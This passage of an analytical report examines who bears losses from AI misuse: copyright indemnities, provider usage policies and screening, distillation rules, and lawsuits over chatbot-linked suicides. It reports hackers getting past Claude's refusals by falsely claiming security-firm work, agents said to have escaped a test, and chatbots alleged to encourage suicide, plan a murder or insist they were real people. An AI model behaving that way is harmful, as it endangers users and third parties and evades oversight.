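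Microsoft introduced the promise and the filters on Azure at almost the same time. Shao (2024), writing for Microsoft in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*, said the company introduced the feature because many customers feared infringement claims. Microsoft gave the same reason for the promise. The most natural reading is that this fear led to both, and that Microsoft designed them to work together. Microsoft would probably have wanted some filter even without the promise, since it was already a defendant itself.

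Anthropic's case shows that lawsuits against an AI provider can be enough to make it screen outputs. In January 2025, Anthropic agreed with the music publishers suing it to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. Those safeguards protect Anthropic whether or not anyone sues its customers.

I think the promise did more to get customers to use filters than to get companies to build them. GitHub could check this by comparing how many business customers blocked matching code before and after November 2023.

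### The largest settlement was about something else

The biggest copyright payment by an AI company arose from the company's own conduct, not its customers'. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over millions of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judge held that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on illegal copies. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that several appeals followed.

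Anthropic's class action settlement with authors pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Under the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of their books but kept claims over its models' output.

A perfect output filter would not have reduced what Anthropic paid in the settlement. The settlement gives AI companies a strong reason to check where they get their books but almost no reason to screen their customers. It also came nearly two years after Microsoft's filters and promise, so it can't explain why Microsoft introduced them. Lawsuits over output remain possible, and the filters address that risk.

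### Why there is no such promise for fraud

None of the five suppliers' copyright promises would pay the victim if a customer used a model to run a scam or make a sexual image of a real person. Google Cloud makes customers solely responsible for how they use its safety filters. Microsoft requires customers to cover Microsoft's losses from uses where a failure could kill or injure someone.

AI companies still restrict harmful uses they don't pay for. Microsoft has let any Azure OpenAI customer turn off the filter for copied text, but has required its approval to turn off the filters for sexual and violent content. If promised payments were the main reason for screening, one would expect Microsoft to control the copied-text filter more tightly. The difference may be partly because a customer who turns off that filter also frees Microsoft from its promise to cover copyright claims. But Microsoft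 must have reasons other than promised payments to control sexual content.

OpenAI similarly restricts how customers use its synthetic voice tool but declines to bear losses from that use. It forbids them to reproduce a person's voice without consent and requires them to disclose that the speech is AI-generated, but it excludes the tool from its indemnity. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to contracts, dates the exclusion to October 2026.

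Copyright claims are easier to cover than harms such as scams, partly because the victims are easier to identify. Books have registered owners, whereas no register lists the people a scammer might cheat. In the Bartz case, the administrator delivered notices to potential claimants for 99.5% of the works.

The cost of a copyright claim is also easier to predict than the cost of fraud. A copyright owner who registered in time can choose damages set by statute, which range from $200 to $150,000 per work, according to the notice in the Bartz case. Copying the same work many times doesn't multiply the award. The owner can instead claim actual losses and the infringer's profits, so an award can exceed $150,000, but a customer who accidentally reproduces one article will rarely owe millions. Fraud losses have no comparable range. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after fraudsters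 used a deepfake video call to deceive an employee.

Software can also compare a paragraph with known books and articles. This catches the most obvious copying but misses close imitation in different words. Software can't detect fraud this way, because an email asking a customer to pay an invoice may be identical whether the invoice is real or fake. A new sexual image may not match anything in a database, and the picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

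An indemnity protects the customer, and in a fraud the customer is often the criminal. Courts generally wouldn't enforce a promise to pay a fraudster's damages. To bear the risk of fraud, an AI company would have to promise to pay the victims instead, as Amazon does for buyers injured by its sellers' products. That promise would be harder for an AI company to carry out, because Amazon can look up the order, but someone cheated by email can seldom show whose model wrote the message.

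## Model API providers: usage policies and their enforcement

Each large provider of a model API publishes a usage policy, a list of what customers may not do with its models, and can cut off anyone who breaks it. The providers forbid customers to cheat people, but they don't repay the victims. They do a fair amount of screening, some of it expensive, even though their contracts leave most of the losses with customers. If companies screened only to avoid losses, these providers would do very little of it.

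### What the policies forbid

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. It bans fraud, malicious hacking, weapons development, intimate images made without consent and the sexual exploitation of children, among many other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) ban many of the same uses, as does the policy of Grok's developer, SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly xAI (SpaceXSI 2026).

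Much of this conduct is already illegal, so these bans mainly let a provider act without waiting for a court. The policies differ more on lawful uses. OpenAI bans real-money gambling and political campaigning. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content, while SpaceXSI bans sexual images of real people but has no general rule against explicit material.

Anthropic also has rules for decisions that can seriously affect someone. If a lender uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to decide on loans, a qualified person must review each recommendation before the lender acts on it, and the applicant must know that AI was involved. An insurer needs the same review before rejecting a claim, but not before paying one in full. The review therefore protects claimants, who have no contract with Anthropic, from wrongful rejections, while the insurer, which is Anthropic's customer, can guard against wrongful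 payments itself.

### Who pays under the contracts

The table compares the business terms of three providers. The OpenAI column mostly follows the May 2025 version of the company's services agreement. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that a newer version has applied since January 2026, but the exceptions to the liability cap that it quotes are the same.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) |
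| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the customer must provide | Accurate account details | Help in verifying its identity and use, on request | Logs, records or access after a suspected breach |
| Monitoring | Yes, with a review process | Yes, by a dedicated team | Allowed, but the customer can choose to have no content stored |
| Sanctions | Limiting or suspending access | Warning, slowing, limiting, suspending or ending access | Blocking single requests, slowing, suspending or ending access |
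| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| What the customer covers | Claims over its applications, its content or its breaches | Claims over its inputs or prohibited uses | Claims over its products, and most claims over its inputs, outputs or breaches |
| What the provider covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

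All three contracts cap what each side can owe the other, but the caps don't apply to indemnities. SpaceXSI's cap also doesn't apply when a customer breaks the company's usage policy, so that customer can owe far more than it paid in fees.

Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year for an API and builds a chatbot that recommends investments. The model makes a mistake, and the company loses $2 million in refunds and lost business. It can recover at most $50,000 from the provider, and probably less, because all three contracts also generally exclude lost profits.

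The people who followed the chatbot's advice lose another $5 million. They never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't bind them and they can sue the provider. If they win, OpenAI or SpaceXSI can require the customer to cover the loss, because the claim concerns the customer's product. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it would probably apply here too, because giving people personal investment advice without a qualified reviewer breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The customer doesn't have to cover any part of a loss that results from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of the law.

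This arrangement resembles a betting exchange's, except that Kalshi generally collects its traders' possible losses in advance, while an API provider has only the customer's promise to pay. A company with $100,000 can't pay $5 million, and the provider would have to bear the rest. So the contracts protect providers well when a solvent company makes a mistake, but badly when someone with no money commits a crime. Providers still have some protection from losses over such crimes, because victims seldom know whose model was involved and a court may not hold the provider responsible for what its customer did.

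SpaceXSI states that its allocation of risk is "reflected in the pricing of the Services", as Tsoy's model would predict. But a fraudster who will never honour the indemnity pays the same low price as an honest company that will.

SpaceXSI also offers a "zero data retention" option. Under it, SpaceXSI deletes the customer's requests and the responses within an hour and keeps no copies for any purpose, including safety. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. But SpaceXSI can then check requests only as they pass through, so it can't later review what an account has been doing or give investigators the messages. If somebody sues over the missing records, the customer has to cover SpaceXSI's losses.

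### How the screening works

A provider can check a customer at several points. When an account opens, it can ask for an email address, a phone number, a payment card or, for some services, an identity document. Classifiers (smaller models or programs trained to recognise certain kinds of content) estimate whether each request or reply is harmful, and can block it. Other software looks for patterns over days or across many accounts. Staff review some of what the software finds, and the provider may then warn, restrict or remove the customer. OpenAI lets customers appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page also describes combining automated systems with human review.

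Classifiers alone aren't enough to enforce usage policies because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged requests are harmful. A provider that closed every flagged account would mostly close innocent customers' accounts.

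Looking at whole accounts instead of single requests can greatly reduce the number of customers wrongly flagged. With the same classifier, an innocent customer who sends 20 requests has about a one in 900,000 chance of triggering three or more false alarms if the errors are independent. The errors often won't be independent, because some customers' legitimate work repeatedly involves requests that look harmful. A company that tests its clients' computer security sends requests that look like a hacker's all day, and a laboratory working on vaccines asks about dangerous viruses.

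Providers offer verified access for this reason. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which eligible customers can apply to use its models with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its usage policies after reviewing who they are, what they plan to do and which safeguards they have. Verification lets safe customers identify themselves, which they cannot do in Hua and Spier's model. It also lets a provider use strict filters without losing the business of every security company that the filters would block.

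Customers can lie about who they are. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They got round Claude's refusals partly by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm. Typing that claim into a chat is easier than passing a check that the firm exists and has permission to test a particular system.

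### Screening before and after access

OpenAI once required developers to get its approval before launching an application. Early on, it had detailed requirements for each type of application, and in February 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval. Two weeks later, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring.

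There is no sign that the responsibility to pay for harm had shifted when OpenAI made this switch. A more likely cause is that reviewing every application by hand becomes very expensive as the number of developers grows, and slows down the honest ones. OpenAI didn't necessarily screen less after the switch, because a developer can describe a harmless application and then build something else, which only monitoring would catch. But a harmful application could now reach the public before anyone at OpenAI had looked at it.

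In November 2026 OpenAI brought back advance approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. OpenRouter, for example, offers developers many companies' models through a single connection. OpenAI may see such an intermediary's thousands of users as one customer, and someone OpenAI has banned could return through the reseller. Suspending the reseller would also cut off all its honest users, so a large reseller has some of the bargaining power that a very large merchant has with an acquirer. It makes sense to check resellers before they reach that size.

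Anthropic forbids resale without its approval. SpaceXSI allows customers to offer its models only as part of their own products, and requires those customers to hold their users to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. Those users may build further products for others, and the original customer is responsible for all of these users. An acquirer is similarly responsible for its merchants, but the card network can charge the acquirer for each fraud or dispute. SpaceXSI would have to learn of the harm before it could act, and would usually have a loss to pass on to the customer only if somebody sued.

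### What counts of misuse can show

Providers publish some of the misuse they find. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies since it began reporting on them in February 2024, or about two a month. The networks included scams, hacking groups and covert influence campaigns. A network can be one person or a large organisation.

Such a count doesn't measure what share of misuse OpenAI catches. If the count doubled, misuse might have doubled, or OpenAI might have started catching 40% of the networks instead of 20%. A provider that doesn't look for misuse will report none. Ranking providers by their counts is therefore unfair, and a provider that feared a bad ranking could improve its rank by looking less.

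Providers could use outside reports to estimate roughly how much abuse they catch. Suppose the police, banks and outside researchers independently find 50 abusive accounts and report them to a provider, which had already caught 15 of them. That suggests the provider catches about 30% of abusive accounts, so if it has caught 600 in all, the true number would be about 2,000. The true number is probably higher still, because careless criminals are easier for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap between the outsiders' findings and the provider's. Providers receive enough outside reports to do this calculation, and publishing the result would be much more informative than another list of cases.

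### The teddy bear

In a November 2025 case, outsiders were the first to find a problem with a toy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The toy was Kumma, a talking teddy bear sold by FoloToy, a small toymaker. Researchers from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it along with other AI toys. The bear told them where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail.

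Within days of the group's report, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy withdrew its toys from sale and announced a safety review. It resumed selling the bear later that month, saying it had spent a week testing and strengthening its safeguards. Journalists then found newer OpenAI models among the options on FoloToy's website, which suggests either that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access or that FoloToy was reaching the models through another company.

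OpenAI faced little risk of liability. No child was known to have been hurt, parents would have sued the toymaker first, and OpenAI's services agreement requires customers to indemnify it against claims over their applications. OpenAI also lost very little by suspending a small customer. The publicity was a bigger threat, especially since OpenAI had announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, five months earlier. A toy company of that size would not want parents to associate the technology with Kumma.

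All of the toy bear's conversations had passed through OpenAI's model, yet OpenAI apparently acted only after the consumer group published its findings. It may not have known that children were the audience, since it no longer required developers to register their applications. Once it did know, it acted much faster than a court or regulator could have. Concern for reputation motivates a provider well when someone else does the testing and the story is easy to tell. It would do less for the victims of a scam run through the same kind of account, because there would be no product to show the public.

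### Customers who copy the model

A customer can also harm the provider itself through distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on its answers. The new model picks up some of the first one's abilities at a small fraction of the cost. The provider collects its usual fees but gains a competitor, so it bears the loss from this kind of misuse.

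Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service to develop competing models, and Anthropic, SpaceXSI and OpenAI have similar rules. OpenAI's new policy is the most detailed. Customers may not use its models to write training material for a substitute, to score or rank another model's answers for training, or to choose which data to train on. These bans apply even if customers do the work for someone else or never train the model themselves. By comparison, OpenAI covers fraud, scams, spam and impersonation in a single line.

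The length of a rule is a poor measure of effort, since distillation needs more explaining than scams do. OpenAI also gives a safety reason for its distillation rule, which is that training on its outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That reason applies to a copied model that could help make a weapon. But the rule goes well beyond the safety problem, because it covers any substitute for OpenAI's products, however harmless or well protected.

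By comparison, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its main models, so it has much less to lose from copying. Its terms in 2025 expressly allowed customers to use its outputs to train other models, including by distillation. The loss-bearing idea predicts this difference well.

Providers can enforce their policies aggressively. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety testing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which an ordinary developer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for coordinated behaviour across the accounts to connect them.

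Anthropic had a very strong incentive to act. At an assumed five cents each, 16 million exchanges would bring in $800,000 in fees, while a rival that caught up a few months sooner could cost Anthropic many times as much. Anthropic also had other reasons to act, because it doesn't offer its services in China and sees the spread of these abilities there as a security risk.

The evidence doesn't quite establish that providers police copying harder than fraud. The companies Anthropic accused of copying got 16 million exchanges, so bearing the loss had not made its screening especially effective. Copying on that scale may also be easier to detect, because it takes millions of requests, while a scammer may need only a few dozen emails. A fair comparison would use the average time between an account's first violation and its closure for each kind of misuse. Providers have these records and could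 publish the averages without revealing how they detect misuse.

### Why similar contracts lead to different screening

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI have the same basic liability cap and similar indemnities. OpenAI and SpaceXSI also both say in their policies that they aim to maximise users' control over how they use the service. If contractual losses determined screening, the three companies should screen about equally.

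In January 2026, while Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested it in the app, on the website and on X. The group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing failing content moderation and poor age verification. The tests covered the consumer product, and business customers may have had different filters. But it's hard to see how a difference in liability could explain why xAI allowed images that its main competitors mostly prevented. xAI's usage policy now explicitly bans undressing real people in images, but the ban's effect depends on enforcement.

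Reputation can explain part of the difference. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which don't want a scandal involving a tool they have built into their products. Musk promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors, so some of its users would have seen stricter filters as a defect. Companies that care about their reputations can therefore screen quite differently, depending on whose approval they need.

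Regulation is a weaker explanation, because the main rules apply to all of these companies. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can sign a code of practice to show how they comply. It covers risks such as help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and suggests measures that include filtering requests and replies and limiting API access to vetted users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the relevant chapter, on safety and security.

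California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't specify which customers they must refuse. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, so both Kumma and an ordinary scam would fall far below the threshold.

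The timing also suggests that these laws weren't the original reason for the strictest screening. Anthropic added much stronger filters against help with chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, before either law's duties began. It was releasing Claude Opus 4 and could no longer rule out that the model would give a novice significant help with such weapons. The company may have hoped to influence the coming rules or to show that strict ones were unnecessary. But it had committed in a 2023 policy to adding such safeguards once its models became capable enough, which fits its founders' long-standing worry about catastrophic misuse.

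Two other pieces of evidence point towards sincere beliefs. Anthropic forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", although no victim could sue over such behavior, no regulator requires the rule, and few customers would leave if it were dropped. In early 2026, Anthropic also risked a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company that cared only about fees would have agreed to those uses. After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

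Government customers can push a provider to loosen its restrictions, but they can also lead it to check more, since a defence ministry won't want its supplier helping foreign hackers. OpenAI now requires customers to get its approval for any use in national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Anthropic may tailor its terms to some government customers' legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Both outcomes depend on negotiations that the public mostly can't see.

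None of these explanations accounts for everything. Beliefs about catastrophe explain how providers treat biology but not how they treat teddy bears, and the reverse is true of reputation. Liability seems to matter most for the copyright filters and, if it includes the loss of a competitive lead, for the rules against copying. All of these motives look fairly weak for fraud, which causes a great deal of harm in small amounts. Fraud rarely makes news about a particular provider, it isn't a catastrophe, and the provider hardly ever pays for the losses.

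### A loss too large to pay

Making providers fully liable would give them a stronger motive to prevent many kinds of misuse, but it would have a limited effect on the worst kind, because even a very rich company cannot pay the damages if the harm is big enough.

Suppose a provider could pay at most $300 billion in damages, and each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that someone uses its model to start a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the provider's own expected loss is only $30 million. Better screening that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the provider's expected loss by only $15 million, so a company that considered only its liability wouldn't pay for it. A tenfold increase in the damage wouldn't change that decision, because the provider still couldn't pay more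 than $300 billion.

Insurance doesn't solve this, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either, and a smaller policy would leave the harm above its limit uncovered. The liability cap in the provider's contracts wouldn't bind the victims of a pandemic, who never agreed to it. The indemnity from the customer responsible would be worth almost nothing, because that customer would be dead, in prison or unable to pay.

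A rule that requires precautions in advance can work better, because the penalty applies even if the catastrophe never happens, but the penalty still has to be large enough. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with screening that costs $200 million a year. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A company facing that fine would find the screening worthwhile if it thought its chance of being fined for not screening was more than about one in eight each year.

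## Lawsuits and laws that put losses on chatbot companies

A large AI company can pay damages for a single death, though no company could cover the losses from a pandemic. Since October 2024, families have been suing chatbot companies over suicides and killings that they blame on conversations with a chatbot. In 2026, nine American states sued OpenAI over similar harms. Chatbot companies had faced almost no such claims before, so the suits offer a chance to see whether companies change their safeguards when they might have to pay.

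### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, upgraded to the $9.99-a-month premium version and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with that character.

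His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024. She argued that the app was a defective product because its characters imitated people so closely, even insisting that they were real. If the app counted as a product, strict liability would spare her from having to prove that the company had been careless. A claim about a product's design is also harder to dismiss as an attack on speech. The company replied that a chatbot isn't a product and that the First Amendment protected its output.

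In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go ahead. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also rejected the argument that software is exempt from strict product liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

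In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not available, so outsiders can't tell how much anyone paid or how the defendants divided the cost.

### Why Garcia sued Google

Google didn't run the app, but Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the underlying technology as Google engineers. She also alleged that Google had refused to release their chatbot in 2021, citing its safety policies. The two men left and started their own company, and Google later supplied it with computing power. In August 2024 Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehired both founders. Garcia's complaint described what remained as "a shell of a company". If that description was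 right, Garcia might have collected little from a judgment against Character Technologies alone.

The court accepted two arguments for suing Google. One was that Google supplied a component of Character.AI's app. Under Florida law, a component supplier can be liable if its part was defective, or if it substantially helped to integrate the part into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips. It would not have been enough for Character.AI to use technology similar to what Google had published.

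Garcia's other argument was that Google aided and abetted the start-up, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its chatbot models and to services it had tailored to the start-up. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

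An ordinary API provider is probably safer from liability, because it sells the same model to everyone and may know little about any one customer's chatbot. The judge contrasted Google's tailored services with Twitter's, which were open to the public. In 2023, the Supreme Court had rejected a claim that Twitter aided the terrorist group Islamic State by letting the group use its services. This distinction gives suppliers a reason to avoid helping customers with safety, since a supplier that studies its model's dangers and works closely with a customer to reduce them may look more like a participant than one that sells access without asking how it is used.

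### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to their lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the chatbot encouraged Adam and helped him plan his death. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation systems flagged Adam's chats for self-harm but did not intervene, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*.

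Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines contrasted ChatGPT's blocking of requests for copyrighted material with its failure to stop conversations about self-harm. By then OpenAI was defending several copyright lawsuits and had promised to cover copyright claims against its business customers, but nobody had sued it over a suicide. We would expect this difference if companies screen more carefully for harms that could lose them money. Another, more innocent explanation is that abruptly ending a conversation with someone in despair might hurt them, while refusing to print a novel hurts nobody.

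OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the lawsuit, said the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Causation will be hard to prove in many of these cases, because people already in distress may be especially likely to confide in a chatbot.

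In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, reported that it was still an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

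### When the user harms somebody else

A woman whose ex-boyfriend was allegedly stalking her sued OpenAI in April 2026. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), begins with negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account the day before she sued, as soon as it learned of the situation. Her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the court made OpenAI keep him off ChatGPT and hand over his chat logs, without first making it pay damages.

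A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If OpenAI wins because it didn't know, chatbot companies will have a reason to monitor less.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a newer suit alleging that the chatbot gave a North Carolina woman a plan for murdering her husband. These cases are closer to ordinary misuse of an AI service than Garcia's or the Raines', because the victim never chose to use the chatbot and the user may be unable to pay damages.

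On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit accuses the company of endangering children, helping people commit violence and misleading the public about safety, and it seeks damages and changes to the product (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state is also conducting a criminal investigation over the university shooting. Uthmeier said OpenAI should pay by "opening up their checkbook" and should also add parental controls (Law360, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*). ChatGPT had introduced parental controls eight months earlier, so he must have meant that the existing ones were inadequate.

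Eight more states filed similar suits on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A company can respond to a deception claim by making its chatbot safer or by promising less, but promising less is less likely to protect it from product-liability claims. The states also cite OpenAI agents that escaped from a test, but that incident concerns the developer's conduct, not a customer's.

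### Did the safeguards change?

| Date | Lawsuit or government action | Change by the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | – | Character.AI's app is no longer rated suitable for 12-year-olds |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI issues safety updates after news of the suit |
| May 2025 | The court lets most of Garcia's case proceed | – |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI publishes a post about its safeguards |
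| 2 September 2025 | – | OpenAI promises parental controls and special handling of sensitive conversations |
| 11–16 September 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry; the Senate holds a hearing | OpenAI announces a system for estimating users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | – | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
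| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | – |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | – |
| July 2026 | – | OpenAI starts alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | – |

OpenAI promised parental controls one week after the Raines sued, but it probably had the idea before that week. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said the work was "already" under way and that the company was announcing its plans early. OpenAI delivered the controls within the month, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The suit may therefore have changed the timing more than the plan. Character.AI's rating had changed before Garcia sued, though after Sewell died.

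A lawsuit over a child's death also attracts press coverage, which gives even a company that is sure of winning a reason to act. The May 2025 ruling is a better test because it raised Character.AI's expected losses without revealing another death. But the company made its biggest change five months later, after the Raines' suit and heavy political pressure. Garcia (2025) testified at the Senate hearing on 16 September, the same day OpenAI announced its age-prediction system. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users* notes that the FTC had opened its inquiry five days earlier.

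Many of the changes protect only teenagers, which fits the political explanation slightly better, because the Senate and the FTC focused mainly on children, while several of the coordinated plaintiffs are adults. A company worried only about damages would also want to protect adults, whose families can sue too. OpenAI's plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer covered adults too, so it fits the liability explanation better than parental controls do.

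SB 243 makes the causes even harder to separate. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users at risk of suicide and to prevent sexually explicit content for minors. It also lets people injured by violations sue for at least $1,000 per violation. So a company that adds a crisis protocol may be following the requirement, trying to avoid damages, or both.

Character.AI's age limit could make financial sense even if only a tiny share of teenagers were at risk. Suppose each death costs the company $10 million and there is one such claim a year for every million teenage users. The expected payout is then $10 a year per teenager. Subscribers pay about $120 a year, but if only one in 20 teenagers subscribes and each of the others brings in $3, average revenue is $8.85. Teenagers as a group would then lose the company money, and because it can't easily tell which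 of them are at risk, excluding them all would be cheaper than finding the few who need protection. These figures are invented, but they show how liability could lead a company to set an age limit without getting any better at recognising a crisis.

OpenAI's July 2026 alerts are narrower. They aren't meant to apply to fiction, gaming or general anger, according to an update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of OpenAI's parental-controls page. The alerts came six weeks after Florida's suit, which was partly about violence, but the university shooting had already given OpenAI a reason to act.

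The lawsuits probably made companies act sooner. The evidence doesn't show that damages mattered more than publicity or regulation, and most of the changes in the table came before Character.AI agreed to settle.

### Speech, products and Section 230

Section 230 protects a website from many claims over what its users post, but a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, wrote in April that no case over AI-generated text had yet seriously tested the law. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, says courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. The Garcia ruling doesn't support Stan's claim, because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the argument that the app wasn't a product.

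Tran suggests that companies have avoided relying on Section 230 because a court might reject that defence and also decide that a model's output isn't speech, which would weaken their First Amendment argument. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won under ordinary defamation law without needing Section 230.

Product claims may also discourage companies from being open about dangers. What a company knew about a danger can affect whether it owes punitive damages, which are meant to punish and not just compensate. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect company lawyers to push for companies to be less candid about AI's risks, because honest warnings can become evidence. Monitoring can also create evidence, as OpenAI's alleged flags on Adam Raine's chats did.

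### Who runs the chatbot and who supplies the model

OpenAI both makes the model behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, so the suits against it don't show what would happen if one company made the model and another ran the chatbot. Character Technologies likewise ran its own model. Plaintiffs have had the most success against companies that do both, but so far they have won only settlements and early rulings, not a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

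Google is the main example of a supplier in these cases. Garcia's claims against Google survived the motion to dismiss, but Google had rehired the start-up's founders and had an unusually close relationship with the start-up. A court could easily treat a supplier differently if it had only sold API access to a company it had no other ties to. If a child were hurt after taking advice from a toy like Kumma, the parents would have a much clearer case against the toymaker than against the supplier.

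### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could make it easier to hold suppliers liable. It counts software and AI systems as products, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Each member state must write the rules into its own law.

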